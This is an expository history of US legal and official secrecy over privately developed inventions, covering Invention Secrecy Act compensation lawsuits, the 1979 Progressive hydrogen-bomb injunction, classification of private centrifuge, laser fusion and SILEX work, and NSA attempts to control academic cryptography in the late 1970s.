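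When the government uses an invention, a court can estimate compensation from the government's purchase records. If nobody uses it, the inventor has no sales or rival offers to cite as evidence of loss. Defense agencies therefore argued that if an invention was meant only for the government and the government did not use it, any loss was wholly speculative.

That argument is reasonable for a weapon with only one possible customer, because the order prevents no other sales. But it is circular if there might be other buyers, because the order stops the inventor from finding out whether they exist. In 1970 Conductron complained that it could not tell most engineers in government and industry that its radar-absorbing material existed.

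### Suing while the order stands

In 1941, Otto Halpern thought of a way to hide objects from radar. He developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under a contract that let him keep ownership of the original invention. He applied for a patent in March 1945, and a secrecy order followed in May. Six years later the Patent Office told him that 14 of his claims were allowable. The order was still in force when he sued in 1956, after the armed services had refused to pay him.

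The government said Halpern could not sue until it lifted the secrecy order. It also argued that the court had no power to hold a closed trial, and that the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold military secrets from a court, ruled out any trial. If these arguments had succeeded, the agency that wanted the invention kept secret could have put off paying him indefinitely.

The district judge dismissed the case, but the Second Circuit, an appeals court in New York, reversed that decision in *Halpern v. United States* (1958). The judges would not assume that Congress had created a right that existed "only at the mercy of government officials". They read the Act as waiving the privilege if a closed trial could protect the secret, and suggested that the stenographers who already typed the Navy's letters about the invention could record the testimony. Halpern won only the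 chance of a trial, but the ruling meant that inventors could sue while a secrecy order was still in force.

Farrand Optical sued over the government's use of a gun sight that its chief engineer, Robert Tripp, had designed for the B-29 bomber. When the Air Force wanted a second supplier, Farrand agreed to share its designs with Eastman Kodak, which built 1,646 of the sights. The government paid Kodak more than $40 million for them and about $5 million for spare parts. A secrecy order covered Tripp's patent application from 1949 to 1954. The district court awarded Farrand $657,622, about 1.5 percent of what the government had paid Kodak.

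On appeal, two of three judges held that the Act covered only government use without the owner's permission. The two judges thought Farrand's claim rested on an implied contract and belonged in the Court of Claims, because the company had been cooperating with the Air Force for years before the order. Judge Charles Clark objected that his colleagues had added a condition not in the statute. Eight judges then reheard the question and split evenly, as the Second Circuit's *Farrand Optical Co., Inc. v. the United States of America* (1963) records. The tie left the district court's jurisdiction intact, and the original three judges considered the remaining issues, including the size of the award.

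A tied vote sets no precedent, so the tie did not settle how the Act treats inventors who approach the military before applying for a patent. A related question was still open in 2010. According to Finnegan's *Honeywell Has Standing Under Invention Secrecy Act* (2010), a law firm's case summary, an appeals court told a trial court to decide whether an inventor must show that the secret application itself led to the government's use of the invention, and whether Honeywell's application had done so.

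### Proving a loss

James Constant invented a way to encode radar signals that could be used to identify vehicles. The government lifted his secrecy order after 15 months, in August 1971, before the Patent Office had approved his claims. The order therefore never delayed his patent, and the government said he had no right to sue. It also argued that the order, like the confinement of tuna boats for security reasons after Pearl Harbor, regulated property without taking it, so the Constitution did not require the government to pay him.

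In *Constant v. United States* (1980), the Court of Claims said that the Invention Secrecy Act compensates inventors for some losses that the Constitution does not cover. The court let Constant sue, but warned that Congress had expected concrete proof of damage. In another case that year, it held that a secrecy order does not automatically entitle anyone to compensation.

Constant lost in 1982. According to the Court of Federal Claims' *Linick v. USA* (2012), which reviews the earlier cases, the judge called his claims "conjectural and speculative". Only Constant's own testimony suggested that potential customers had been interested or that the order had interfered with sales. The judge also noted that Constant had never asked the Patent Office to modify the order so that he could show potential customers the invention. This criticism was harsh, because Constant had asked the office to lift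 the order, explaining that he needed to disclose the invention to develop it, and Davis had already treated that as an equivalent request.

In August 1987 Alton Hornback asked the Air Force to pay for damage from a secrecy order on his missile guidance application. It refused 13 months later, and he sued while the order was still in force. According to the Federal Circuit (1994), the appeals court for patent cases, he agreed to postpone his claim for government use until the order ended. That left only his claim for damage from secrecy, and the district court found too little evidence of damage to hold a trial. It also rejected his argument that the government had taken his property in violation of the Fifth Amendment. *Alton B. Hornback v. United States* records that the district court held section 183 to be an inventor's only remedy for damage from a secrecy order, and that the appeals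 court affirmed the decision.

Hornback represented himself in *Hornback v. US* (2005) and lost again at the Federal Circuit, because earlier rulings had already settled his claim. By 2010 he had his patent and was seeking payment for the government's later use of the invention, but the Federal Circuit held in *Hornback v. United States* (2010) that section 183 did not cover use after a patent issues. The judges in *Farrand* had described the usual remedy for that period as an infringement claim against the government in the Court of Claims.

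Davis described the Act as more generous than the Constitution, but the *Hornback* courts held that it also replaces the constitutional claim. An inventor who cannot prove damage under the Act therefore cannot bring a Fifth Amendment claim instead.

*Linick* shows most clearly how a judge tries to work out what would have happened without a secrecy order. James Linick, a semi-retired engineer, designed munitions that could correct their course in flight. In 1995 he sold two patents to the Swedish arms maker Bofors for $2 million. The Patent Office put one of his later applications under a secrecy order in August 2002 and two more in 2008, all at the Army's request or in line with its security concerns. He asked for $2.5 million. An Army patent lawyer testified that the Army had no interest in developing the inventions but wanted them kept secret for national security.

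Linick filed his claim with the Army in March 2008, and the Army did not give him a substantive answer until February 2011. By then he had sued, and the court had let him testify early because his health was failing.

Judge Thomas Wheeler compared Linick's sales efforts before and after the first secrecy order. Between 1999 and 2002, Linick could describe his technology freely, but the Army and several American and German contractors showed no serious interest. After the order, he met officials from Japan, India and South Korea, and none followed up. Linick said that bringing only a business card to the Japanese meeting had put the colonel in a bad mood, but Wheeler thought the language barrier was a better explanation. Wheeler rejected the claim, partly because no foreign government had mentioned the secrecy order as a reason for not buying.

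The earlier refusals are good evidence that Linick had little to lose. The lack of complaints from customers is much weaker evidence, since people who have not seen an invention can't say whether they would have bought it. Linick argued that because he could not describe what he was selling, he could not attract enough interest to justify asking for a modified order. Wheeler answered that Linick "cannot have it both ways". Linick's own lawyer had weakened the argument by testifying that Linick could disclose the essential elements anyway. Comparing sales before and after an order also can't show the losses of inventors who apply for a patent before they approach any customers, as many sensibly do.

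Richard Weiss had the same difficulty in *Weiss v. United States* (2001), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts. The government had twice ordered him to keep his "smart wing skins" for aircraft secret. The judge found that he had a bright idea but no evidence that it was valuable, since he could not name any actual or potential customer at home or abroad.

Most people under secrecy orders never appear in court records. Jim Geer, for example, who owned a ten-person software company, applied in April 2000 for a patent on a way to track stealth aircraft. He had no connection to the military, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Congratulations, your genius patent is now a military secret*. The Air Force had him put under a secrecy order, but he eventually persuaded it to relent and received his patent in 2011. Others may have suffered no loss, lacked money for a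 lawyer, or concluded from *Constant* that they could not prove a loss. Companies with strong claims may also settle, as ITT and General Electric did, so judges may see a disproportionate share of weak ones. Although the opinions show what courts require, they are therefore not a reliable guide to how many inventors lost money.

### The hydrogen bomb article

None of these compensation cases decided whether the government may silence a private person. A court came closest to deciding that question in 1979, in a case under the Atomic Energy Act.

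*The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, asked Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had taken only a few undergraduate science courses, for an article on nuclear secrecy. According to *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981), he spent six months reading, interviewing Energy Department officials, and visiting weapons plants and museums. DeVolpi, Marsh and their two colleagues worked at Argonne National Laboratory, and the magazine sent them a draft to review.

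The four reviewers found serious technical errors in the draft, along with some plausible ideas new to them. They thought any competent physicist who worked on the problem would probably arrive at the same ideas. The draft gave no sizes or proportions, and they estimated that a country starting from it would need a multibillion-dollar program to build a bomb. Most of them saw no harm in publishing it. But George Stanford warned the magazine that it might make the hydrogen bomb seem less mysterious and so prompt research that would not otherwise have begun.

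The Energy Department learned of the article from George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, not through any reporting duty. A graduate student who had received a draft gave it to Rathjens. He urged the editors not to print it, and when they refused, he sent it to the department. The editors then submitted their final version and asked officials to check its accuracy. The department replied that it contained Restricted Data. On March 8, 1979, the government asked a federal court to stop publication, and the next day the court temporarily blocked it.

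The court heard part of the case in secret. Morland and the editors refused security clearances because accepting them would have restricted what they could write. Their lawyers attended the secret hearing without them and could not tell them what was said there.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin accepted that courts must presume a prior restraint to be unconstitutional. The magazine's editors said that all the information in their article was already public. The government replied that some of it was not, and that even public facts could become dangerous once someone selected and combined them. Warren read statements from experts on both sides, including the physicist Hans Bethe, who supported the government. He concluded that the article contained ideas vital to the hydrogen bomb that he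 could not find in public sources.

Warren did not think that anyone could build a hydrogen bomb from the article alone, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid unproductive approaches and "move faster". Only five countries had the weapon about 26 years after the first American test, and he took this as a sign that the ideas were less obvious than the editors claimed. He also cited French physicists in the late 1930s, who had overlooked a basic feature of the nuclear chain reaction without anyone noticing for about a year.

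Warren also had to address two Supreme Court cases. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Court had said the government could stop the publication of troop movements in wartime. Warren considered publishing the design of a hydrogen bomb comparable, since a nuclear war could begin without warning. In 1971, the Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam. Warren said those papers were historical and the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment. He added that, unlike the Pentagon Papers case, the one before him rested on a specific statute, the Atomic Energy Act.

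Warren relied most heavily on what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped the article, he would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct the mistake. If he wrongly allowed it, he thought he might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

This argument could justify banning almost any publication with a remote chance of contributing to a catastrophe. It is also hard to reconcile with the test from the Pentagon Papers case, which requires grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Warren said the government had met that test, but he acknowledged that a country that read the article would still need a large, sophisticated industry and a team of talented scientists. He had good reason to consider the harm grave and irreparable, but he hardly showed that it was immediate.

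Warren offered the two sides a panel of five mediators before he imposed the injunction, but the editors refused. According to the Press' *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979), their lawyer said their First Amendment rights were not negotiable, and Warren said he had hoped to avoid setting "a dangerous precedent".

Others soon made the injunction pointless. That spring a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a weapons report, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, but Warren kept the injunction in place. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, described the bomb's design in a letter to Senator Charles Percy, and a Madison newspaper printed the letter on September 16. The government dropped its case the next day.

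In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeals on October 1 without deciding whether Warren had been right, and the magazine published Morland's article in November. DeVolpi and colleagues described the delay of about six months as the longest prior restraint on publication in American history. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that Warren's opinion is still a precedent for judges. The precedent is weak because the opinion was a trial judge's preliminary ruling, made under time pressure, and other courts are free to ignore it.

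### Secrecy orders and encryption code

Courts have tested the Invention Secrecy Act even less. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic sued the Air Force in Michigan in 2014 over secrecy orders on their invention. They asked for compensation and argued that the Act violated the First Amendment by stopping them from talking to potential customers. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2016), the court dismissed the free speech claim in September 2015 because the government had already lifted the orders and the alleged injury was in the past. That December the government agreed to pay $63,000 to settle the rest of the case.

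Financial Advisor's *Congratulations, Your Genius Patent Is Now a Military Secret* described this as one of the few times the government had paid private inventors for a secret application. The payment also ended a lawsuit that might have seriously threatened the Act. Whatever the Air Force's reasons, the case shows how hard it is to get a constitutional ruling. The government can also lift a secrecy order when someone challenges it, which frees that inventor to speak but leaves the law in place for everyone else.

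A similar case, *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, concerned export controls. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him that the program was a munition and that he needed an export license to post it online, where foreigners could read it. He sued in 1995. A federal judge in San Francisco held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech under the First Amendment, and later ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

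In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a license, that some applications had no firm deadline, and that courts could not review a refusal. In September the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before any rehearing. Bernstein's lawsuit ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the new rules, and it left no appeals court precedent on this kind of licensing.

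### The constitutional case for and against each law

Critics of the Invention Secrecy Act can use much of the *Bernstein* panel's argument. Agency officials obtain and renew secrecy orders under a vague standard, no judge has to approve them, and the inventor's appeal goes to the Secretary of Commerce. In 1980 the House Committee on Government Operations found that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate. The Act also restricts publication more than the encryption rules did. By 1999 those rules let Bernstein publish his code in a printed book, while an inventor under the strictest kind of secrecy order cannot publish in any form.

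The best defense of the Act is that inventors who want to speak freely can publish instead of applying for a patent. If they ask the government for an exclusive right, it can reasonably attach some conditions, and they can claim compensation for losses. The Supreme Court accepted a related argument in *Snepp v. United States* (1980), when it enforced a former CIA officer's secrecy agreement.

But patent applicants sign no such agreement, and abandoning the application does not free them to speak, because the secrecy order stays in force. This is the weakest point in the defense. Congress could largely fix it by letting applicants withdraw before an order takes effect, as Japan does. The compensation cases weaken the defense further, since a right to payment does little to justify the restriction if hardly anyone can prove a loss.

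The Atomic Energy Act is easier to defend when the government seeks an injunction against publishing a detailed bomb design, because the possible harm is enormous, a court cannot undo it, and the government must first persuade a judge. Even a judge who found Warren's reasoning too loose might block an article that gave a particular hostile country the information it lacked for a weapon it was about to build.

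But the Act also covers harmless facts about reactor fuel, and the hearing before a judge protects only people the government takes to court. Others who fear prosecution may stay quiet. Warren held that the Act was neither vague nor too broad "as applied to this case", so another court could uphold it for weapon designs and reject it for less dangerous private work.

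## Private nuclear research under classification

Companies that work on nuclear technology usually deal with the Atomic Energy Act in talks with officials, long before anyone considers going to court. Three of these cases are fairly well documented. Two involved methods of enriching uranium, which can produce either reactor fuel or bomb material, and the third involved an attempt to produce fusion energy with lasers.

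### The gas centrifuge

Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that uranium bombs and most reactors need. A gas centrifuge spins a uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope drifts toward the wall, leaving slightly more uranium-235 near the center. One machine separates very little, so a plant links many of them in a cascade. The Manhattan Project dropped the method because its centrifuges kept breaking down.

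Gernot Zippe, an Austrian scientist taken prisoner by the Soviet Union, helped solve that problem there with a short, simple machine. According to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), the Atomic Energy Commission brought him to Washington in 1957 to describe it, then recruited him to reproduce it at the University of Virginia. By 1960 several American companies also wanted to develop centrifuges, and the Commission learned of their plans because they approached it. According to Burr (2015), an analyst at the archive, General Electric and Dow Chemical hoped to do the work without classification.

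The Commission had serious reasons to refuse. Union Carbide, which managed the Commission's Oak Ridge laboratory, reported in February 1960 that it "would not be too difficult" to build a small secret plant that could supply a few bombs. Such a plant would fit in a modest building and need about four megawatts of power, compared with hundreds or even thousands for gaseous diffusion, the existing method. The company thought a country like Sweden could be producing bomb material in about five years, and one like Israel or Brazil in six and a half. A Union Carbide team of no more than 15 people later built and ran a cascade within 15 months, starting from the Soviet design.

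The team's success showed how much a small group could do with a good design, which was an argument for keeping designs secret. But this design had come from the Soviet Union, and West Germany and the Netherlands were developing centrifuges openly. John McCone, the Commission's chairman, told a closed congressional hearing that controlling the secret might be almost impossible, but that "it is worth trying". American diplomats persuaded the West Germans and the Dutch to classify their new work, as the British already had. Someone leaked the talks to a trade publication, and in October 1960 the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* reported the new route to a bomb on their front pages.

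At home the Commission relied on permits. Its staff proposed that any company that wanted the Commission's secret centrifuge data should follow its security rules, share all the technical data the company produced, and let the government use the company's inventions in return for a royalty. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, the staff noticed that a company could avoid these terms by not asking for the data. In April 1961 the Commission applied the terms whether or not a company wanted the data. Some companies had questioned both the need for secrecy and the Commission's claim to their results.

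By 1964 the Commission's contractors were far ahead of private industry, and its staff wanted to end private access to its centrifuge data. They considered forbidding private people to share or receive any such information, but rejected the idea because it would raise "in the sharpest focus" the question of whether the government was taking property without compensation. They drafted a different regulation, which never took effect. Quist reports that the Commission still asked four companies with permits to stop their centrifuge research in the mid-to-late 1960s, and all four did. Companies in this field depended on the Commission for data and often for contracts, which may be why the four complied without a regulation.

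In 1964 Union Carbide estimated that an industrial country would need eight years to build a centrifuge plant on its own, but five if it had some technical knowledge of the American work. For a moderately industrial country, the estimates were nine years and seven. By these estimates, secrecy could delay a country by two or three years, which could be valuable if diplomats used the time well.

In the mid-1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge designs from a Dutch plant. Pakistan used them to build a secret enrichment plant, and Khan's organization later supplied Iran and North Korea. The Dutch had classified their work, but that did not stop an insider from stealing it. Still, Pakistan needed a thief and a secret buying network to get machines that West German companies might have sold openly without classification.

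The four American companies were not involved. Stopping their work left fewer places for a spy to look, but the country lost whatever they would have developed. Meanwhile Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German consortium, brought centrifuges to industrial scale. Arthur Hartman, a State Department official, had warned in 1960 that German industry might suspect Washington of using secrecy to protect its monopoly on reactor fuel. The suspicion was natural because the Commission both sold enriched uranium and decided who could study cheaper ways of making it.

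### KMS Fusion

The Commission had a similar conflict of interest in laser fusion, where its own laboratory was a rival of the company it was regulating.

Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen. In 1968 the Commission sent Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, to a fusion conference in the Soviet Union. French, Italian and Soviet researchers were then trying to heat fusion fuel with lasers. Brueckner simulated a laser beam striking a small sphere of fuel. In the simulation, the surface boiled away, and the pressure crushed the rest of the sphere until it gave off large numbers of neutrons, a sign of fusion. He told Wellerstein (2008), in *Interview of Keith Brueckner*, that he had not expected this result. He was already a consultant to KMS Industries, run by the physicist and entrepreneur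 Keeve Siegel, who set up KMS Fusion in Michigan to develop the idea.

The government learned of the discovery when Brueckner went to the Commission's headquarters and told its director of classification, who suggested that he apply for patents. Brueckner already had ties to the government. He had been a consultant at Los Alamos in 1953, shortly after the first hydrogen bomb test, and the government had paid for his early laser studies. He remembered the money coming from the Commission, but Scienceline's *The twisted tale of laser fusion* (2015), which reports a talk by Wellerstein, says it came from the Defense Department.

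In October 1969 officials ordered Brueckner and Siegel to suspend their work immediately. A hydrogen bomb also compresses its fusion fuel, and officials thought Brueckner was trying to profit from what he had learned as a government contractor. According to Scienceline, officials threatened Brueckner with jail when the two men persisted.

The Commission had no regulation for such a case, because it had shelved its draft on private data that January. It fell back on the no-fund contracts of the 1950s, in which companies accepted its secrecy rules. Two years earlier, its own lawyers had called such compulsory contracts "very unorthodox", because governments normally control people by issuing rules rather than negotiating with them.

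About forty years later, Brueckner told Wellerstein without bitterness that the Commission had been strict but reasonable, and had delayed the work by only a few months. Wellerstein noted that the letters written at the time give a different impression. Brueckner's view may have softened over the years.

The officials had some reason for suspicion. At the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, John Nuckolls had been working in secret since 1960 on a related method, in which lasers heat the inside of a tiny metal cavity, called a hohlraum, and X-rays from its walls compress the fuel. Brueckner said that he had not known about this work, but he accepted that his knowledge of the hydrogen bomb, which he still had after changing employers, had in some way affected his early designs.

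Siegel's company, KMS, also had a strong complaint. Siegel told newspapers that the government was trying to silence it. In May 1972 officials let Nuckolls speak about laser fusion at a public conference, and in September he published an outline of the method in *Nature*. Brueckner was upset because classification had stopped him from making some of the same points in his own earlier papers. There may have been good reasons to release the idea in 1972, but the government decided when to release it, and KMS lost much of its lead.

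Brueckner's patent for fuel pellets took longer. He applied in July 1970, and a secrecy order imposed that October lasted four years. An appeals court ruled in his favor in 1980, and the patent was issued in October 1981, seven years after he left KMS.

In 1974 KMS announced that it had produced fusion neutrons, and visitors from Livermore were impressed. But the company had expected to ignite its fuel with about a thousand joules of laser energy, roughly a thousandth of what was needed. In January 1975 an official advisory panel recommended that industry take part in laser fusion research, according to LLE's *Special Atomic Energy Commission*, a page by the University of Rochester's laser laboratory. That March Siegel had a fatal stroke while asking Congress for support. KMS survived as a government contractor. *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc* (1978), a report by Congress's auditors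 at the GAO, praised the company's "unique contributions" to making fuel targets.

KMS's original plan would probably have failed even without secrecy, because the lasers of the time were far too weak. The government gained little by classifying the basic idea of compression, which it released within three years. It had a better case for classifying the hohlraum, which stayed secret longer and was closer to the design of a bomb.

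By 1980, the Energy Department could classify even arguments about whether this research should be secret. Hugh DeWitt and Ray Kidder, two Livermore physicists, sent the University of California's regents a memo about declassifying this kind of fusion research, and the department immediately classified it.

### SILEX

The third case began in Australia, where the company Silex Systems developed a way to enrich uranium with lasers tuned to affect molecules containing one isotope more than those containing the other. Silex stands for Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation.

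American officials learned about the process directly through a business deal. In 1996 Silex agreed to develop it with the United States Enrichment Corporation, which the US government still owned. The American and Australian governments signed an agreement on the technology in 1999. In June 2001 the Secretary of Energy declared some private information about the process to be Restricted Data, the first such decision under the department's rule on private work.

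By then the company had been working on the process for years. Quist describes an exception to the born-secret principle that may explain the delay, though he does not connect it with SILEX. Under notices the Commission issued in 1967 and 1972, research on new ways of separating isotopes stayed unclassified until it showed a "reasonable potential" for producing practical quantities of nuclear material. In the 1972 notice, according to FAS, the Commission also told anyone who had demonstrated a process to notify it, so that it could tell them what to classify and report.

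This compromise is sensible in some ways, because most new separation methods fail and classifying all of them from the start would burden many researchers to protect very little. But researchers have to recognize when their work has become promising enough to report, and the restrictions take effect just as investors and customers become interested.

Work on SILEX continued under classification. General Electric took up the technology in 2006, and in 2012 its joint venture received a US license for a commercial plant in North Carolina. The venture never built the plant. The weaker market for enriched uranium after the 2011 Fukushima accident seems a more likely reason than secrecy.

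The case for classifying the SILEX laser process resembles the case for classifying centrifuges. If a laser plant were small and efficient, a government could hide it, and a published design might save that government years of work. There is no public sign that another country has copied SILEX, but this is weak evidence that secrecy worked, because even companies that had all the secrets have found the process hard to commercialize.

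The government had classified private nuclear work before SILEX. FAS initially called SILEX unique, then published a correction. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, who directed the Energy Department's classification office, remembered at least one other case, involving a different laser method for separating isotopes. His predecessor, Bryan Siebert, mentioned KMS.

### How the government found out

The companies and inventors behind these three inventions came forward because they wanted something from the government. American centrifuge companies wanted to enter a field that the Commission controlled, Brueckner and Siegel wanted permission to continue their work, and Silex wanted an American partner. None of the inventions seems to have reached the government through the Act's 180-day duty to report. A patent application can take the place of a report, but officials had already known about Brueckner's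 work for about nine months when he filed one.

The duty may still have had some influence. Someone who knows the law requires a report has one more reason to call the classification office early, and Brueckner had enough experience of secret work to recognize the danger. Officials also approached people themselves. Weston-Dawkes told FAS of "a long history of us going out to people" in private industry whose work might need review. For centrifuges, the most important information came from Zippe, a returning prisoner whom no American reporting duty could have covered.

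These cases are on record because they led to a dispute, a public notice or a historian's interest. Most encounters lead to none of these, and the record leaves out companies that dropped an idea after a quiet conversation or decided not to mention it to anyone. Brueckner's case is the famous one, but it was mild when measured by the length of the secrecy order. In 1980 the orders that the Energy Department had renewed on privately owned patent applications lasted 11 years on average, nearly three times as long as his.

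These three cases show that officials can end research at four companies with a request, and that a company can raise money and hire scientists while its main idea is classified. Three cases are too few to establish how common either outcome is. All of them concern enrichment or physics close to that of the hydrogen bomb, where the argument for secrecy is strongest, so they are a poor guide to how officials treat ordinary reactor engineering.

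They are even less useful for measuring what secrecy prevented. The Energy Department told the House Committee on Government Operations in 1980 that the born-secret principle was as vital in an age of proliferation and terrorism as it had been after the Second World War. The department may have been right, but if a foreign weapons program had stalled for lack of an American company's data, the evidence would probably be secret too.

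### Fusion and enrichment companies today

Enrichment companies now expect classification from the start. They need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to run a plant, and they can handle Restricted Data only after their staff and buildings have security clearance. Global Laser Enrichment, a joint venture of Silex and the Canadian uranium company Cameco, works under these rules. In 2025 it applied for a license to build a SILEX plant in Paducah, Kentucky.

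Formal decisions to classify private work seem to be very rare. *Nuclear Secrecy* (Secrecy News, 2021) reported that the government had last made one in 2001. Few private discoveries since then may have been sensitive enough, or officials and companies may settle most questions through licenses, contracts and informal advice, without a formal decision by the Secretary.

Classification is less of a concern for most fusion companies. Many of them confine hot fuel with magnets, which has little to do with weapons. Laser fusion is more closely related to weapons, but the Energy Department declassified most of it in the early 1990s, including the basic idea of the hohlraum. In December 2022 Livermore's National Ignition Facility got more energy out of a fusion target than its lasers had delivered to it. Annie Kritcher, who led the design of that experiment, later co-founded Inertia, which hopes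 to build laser fusion power plants. Weapons scientists who join such companies are in a similar position to Brueckner's, except that far more of what they know is now public.

In 2024 Congress placed fusion machines under the licensing rules for radioactive materials and particle accelerators, which are lighter than those for reactors. It did not change the definition of Restricted Data, which covers data on the use of "special nuclear material" to produce energy. Congress introduced that term in 1954 to replace "fissionable material", and Quist explains that it was meant to include fusion fuels such as tritium. Tritium is not on the list of special nuclear materials today, but the Act allows officials to add materials to the list. If they added tritium, data on using it to produce energy would become Restricted Data unless the government had already declassified it.

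## The NSA and private code research, 1977 to 1981 and 2026

Congress never passed a law for codes like the one for atomic energy. When people outside the government have made discoveries about codes, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, has had to rely on patent and export laws or ask for cooperation. It first faced this problem on a large scale in the late 1970s, when university researchers took up cryptography, the study of codes. The problem returned in 2026, after AI models found weaknesses in codes that protect the internet.

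### Professors take up codes

For decades, few people outside governments needed strong codes. Then banks began to move money by computer, and companies wanted to protect their data. Academics invented public-key systems, in which anyone may know the key that locks a message because only a different, private key opens it. The National Science Foundation funded some of this research.

Agency staff responded by claiming powers they did not have. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, a researcher who worked with the NSA told the foundation in June 1975 that only the NSA could legally fund research in cryptography. The foundation's lawyers could find no such law, and the NSA's legal office did not know of one. In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the foundation and suggested that a presidential directive gave them control over all cryptographic work. Fred Weingarten, who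 handled the grants, replied that he had already checked this claim. The officials later remarked that they would have to get a law passed.

Weingarten agreed to send them research proposals for comment but would not accept secret reviews of the form "Don't support this but I can't tell you why". Three weeks later one of the officials, Cecil Corry, thanked the foundation for its willingness to consider the security implications of grants. The head of Weingarten's division told his superiors that he had not agreed to this.

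That July another NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that publishes research journals. He warned that academics who discussed their work on cryptography could be breaking export laws. The State Department's export rules treated encryption devices as munitions and covered unpublished technical data about them, so describing new work to foreigners might count as an unlicensed export.

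The Senate Intelligence Committee investigated and concluded that Meyer had written on his own initiative. It found no government harassment of researchers, but thought the vague rules were "not conducive to creative scholarly work". Engineers who read the letter in 1977 could not have known whether the agency endorsed it.

The threat was also legally doubtful. In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the president's science adviser that the export rules were unconstitutional where they imposed a prior restraint on private scientists' cryptographic ideas. It thought a narrower system of review before publication might be lawful if it had precise guidelines and procedural safeguards. The government did not publish the opinion, but a House subcommittee did in 1980. Admiral Inman, the NSA's director, disagreed with it. He testified that people hire lawyers to give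 "opinions that will support the positions you have taken", and that both sides had done so.

### The Davida and Nicolai orders

The agency had stronger legal authority when a researcher applied for a patent. In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on a cipher device for keeping intruders out of computers. The National Science Foundation had supported his research. His university protested, and the press took up the case.

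Inman later called the order a bureaucratic error. Middle managers at the agency had requested it even though the material had already appeared in the open literature, and nobody there had the job of challenging them. He set up a higher-level committee to review such requests. The committee decided that the order was unwarranted, and the government lifted it.

The same year, Carl Nicolai and three other inventors received a secrecy order on a device for scrambling radio conversations. Inman had authorized this one himself. The agency's reviewers had disagreed about whether the invention needed secrecy, and he told the journal *Science* that in cases of uncertainty "we should err on the side of national security". The government also lifted this order before the end of the year.

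Inman's explanation is hard to reconcile with the Invention Secrecy Act. For a private invention, an agency must conclude that publication "would" harm national security, and disagreement among reviewers is better evidence that it "might". The Davida order was more clearly a mistake, because it could not keep already published material secret. But the new committee reviewed that order only after publicity had brought it to Inman's attention, and an inventor who obeyed quietly might have waited much longer for a review.

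The agency rarely used this power on new inventions. In 1980 it had seven secrecy orders in force, six of them on inventions from the 1930s and one dating from 1967.

### Inman's case for control

*Science* published its interview with Inman in October 1978. It was the first that any NSA director had given to the press. He made a fuller case in a public speech the following January, describing two dangers. The agency gathers intelligence partly by exploiting weaknesses in foreign codes. If American academics discovered and published the same methods, foreign governments could improve their codes, and the agency would lose the intelligence. Academics might also discover and publish the principles behind the agency's own coding devices, which could make the devices useless.

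Inman thought the law gave him too little power to prevent this. A secrecy order could bind only people who applied for patents, and he knew of no limits on publishing private cryptographic work within the United States. *Science* reported that the agency wanted authority like that in the Atomic Energy Act. The House Committee on Government Operations found "no shred of evidence" that private ideas in cryptography were already born secret.

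In his speech, Inman proposed restrictions milder than those in the Atomic Energy Act. He said they should cover only a central core of critical information. The government would bear the burden of proof and need a court's approval, perhaps from a special court that could handle secrets. Anyone who lost money would receive full and prompt compensation.

Researchers had some reason to doubt the last promise. In 1947 Edward Hebern, who founded the country's first cipher machine company, claimed $50 million from the armed services because they had used his ideas without paying him. The government settled the claim for $30,000 in 1958. Congress gave more to three of the government's own cryptologists, voting them $100,000 each between 1956 and 1964 for secret inventions.

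At a hearing in March 1980, Inman said that the House Intelligence Committee had seen documented cases in which the country had lost vital information through publication, but he could not describe them publicly. David Kahn, a historian of codes, argued that no one should limit the study of cryptography at all. Davida agreed, and added that a rule aimed only at applications would also restrict basic research, because a cheap microprocessor could turn a theoretical procedure into a working cipher machine almost overnight.

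At the same hearing Inman conceded that policing ideas would be extraordinarily difficult, and that no system would work unless the people it regulated agreed to it. He also said that the government had already examined every idea that outside researchers had published, usually years before. If that was true, the agency would have learned very little from a reporting duty. It worried about what foreign governments would learn from American journals, and to prevent that it needed researchers not to publish.

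Research grants gave the NSA another way to gain influence. In September 1978 the director of the National Science Foundation suggested that the NSA run its own program of unclassified university research, costing perhaps $2 million to $3 million. In August 1980 Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the public-key system RSA, learned that the foundation would not pay for parts of his latest proposal. Inman called him the next day to say that the NSA wanted to fund the work.

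Adleman said he would not take the NSA's money in that climate. He worried that the agency might want to classify his results and cut off his funds if he refused. His fear was reasonable, since a grant could have given officials the authority to classify his results, which they did not have over independent research.

### Voluntary review of papers

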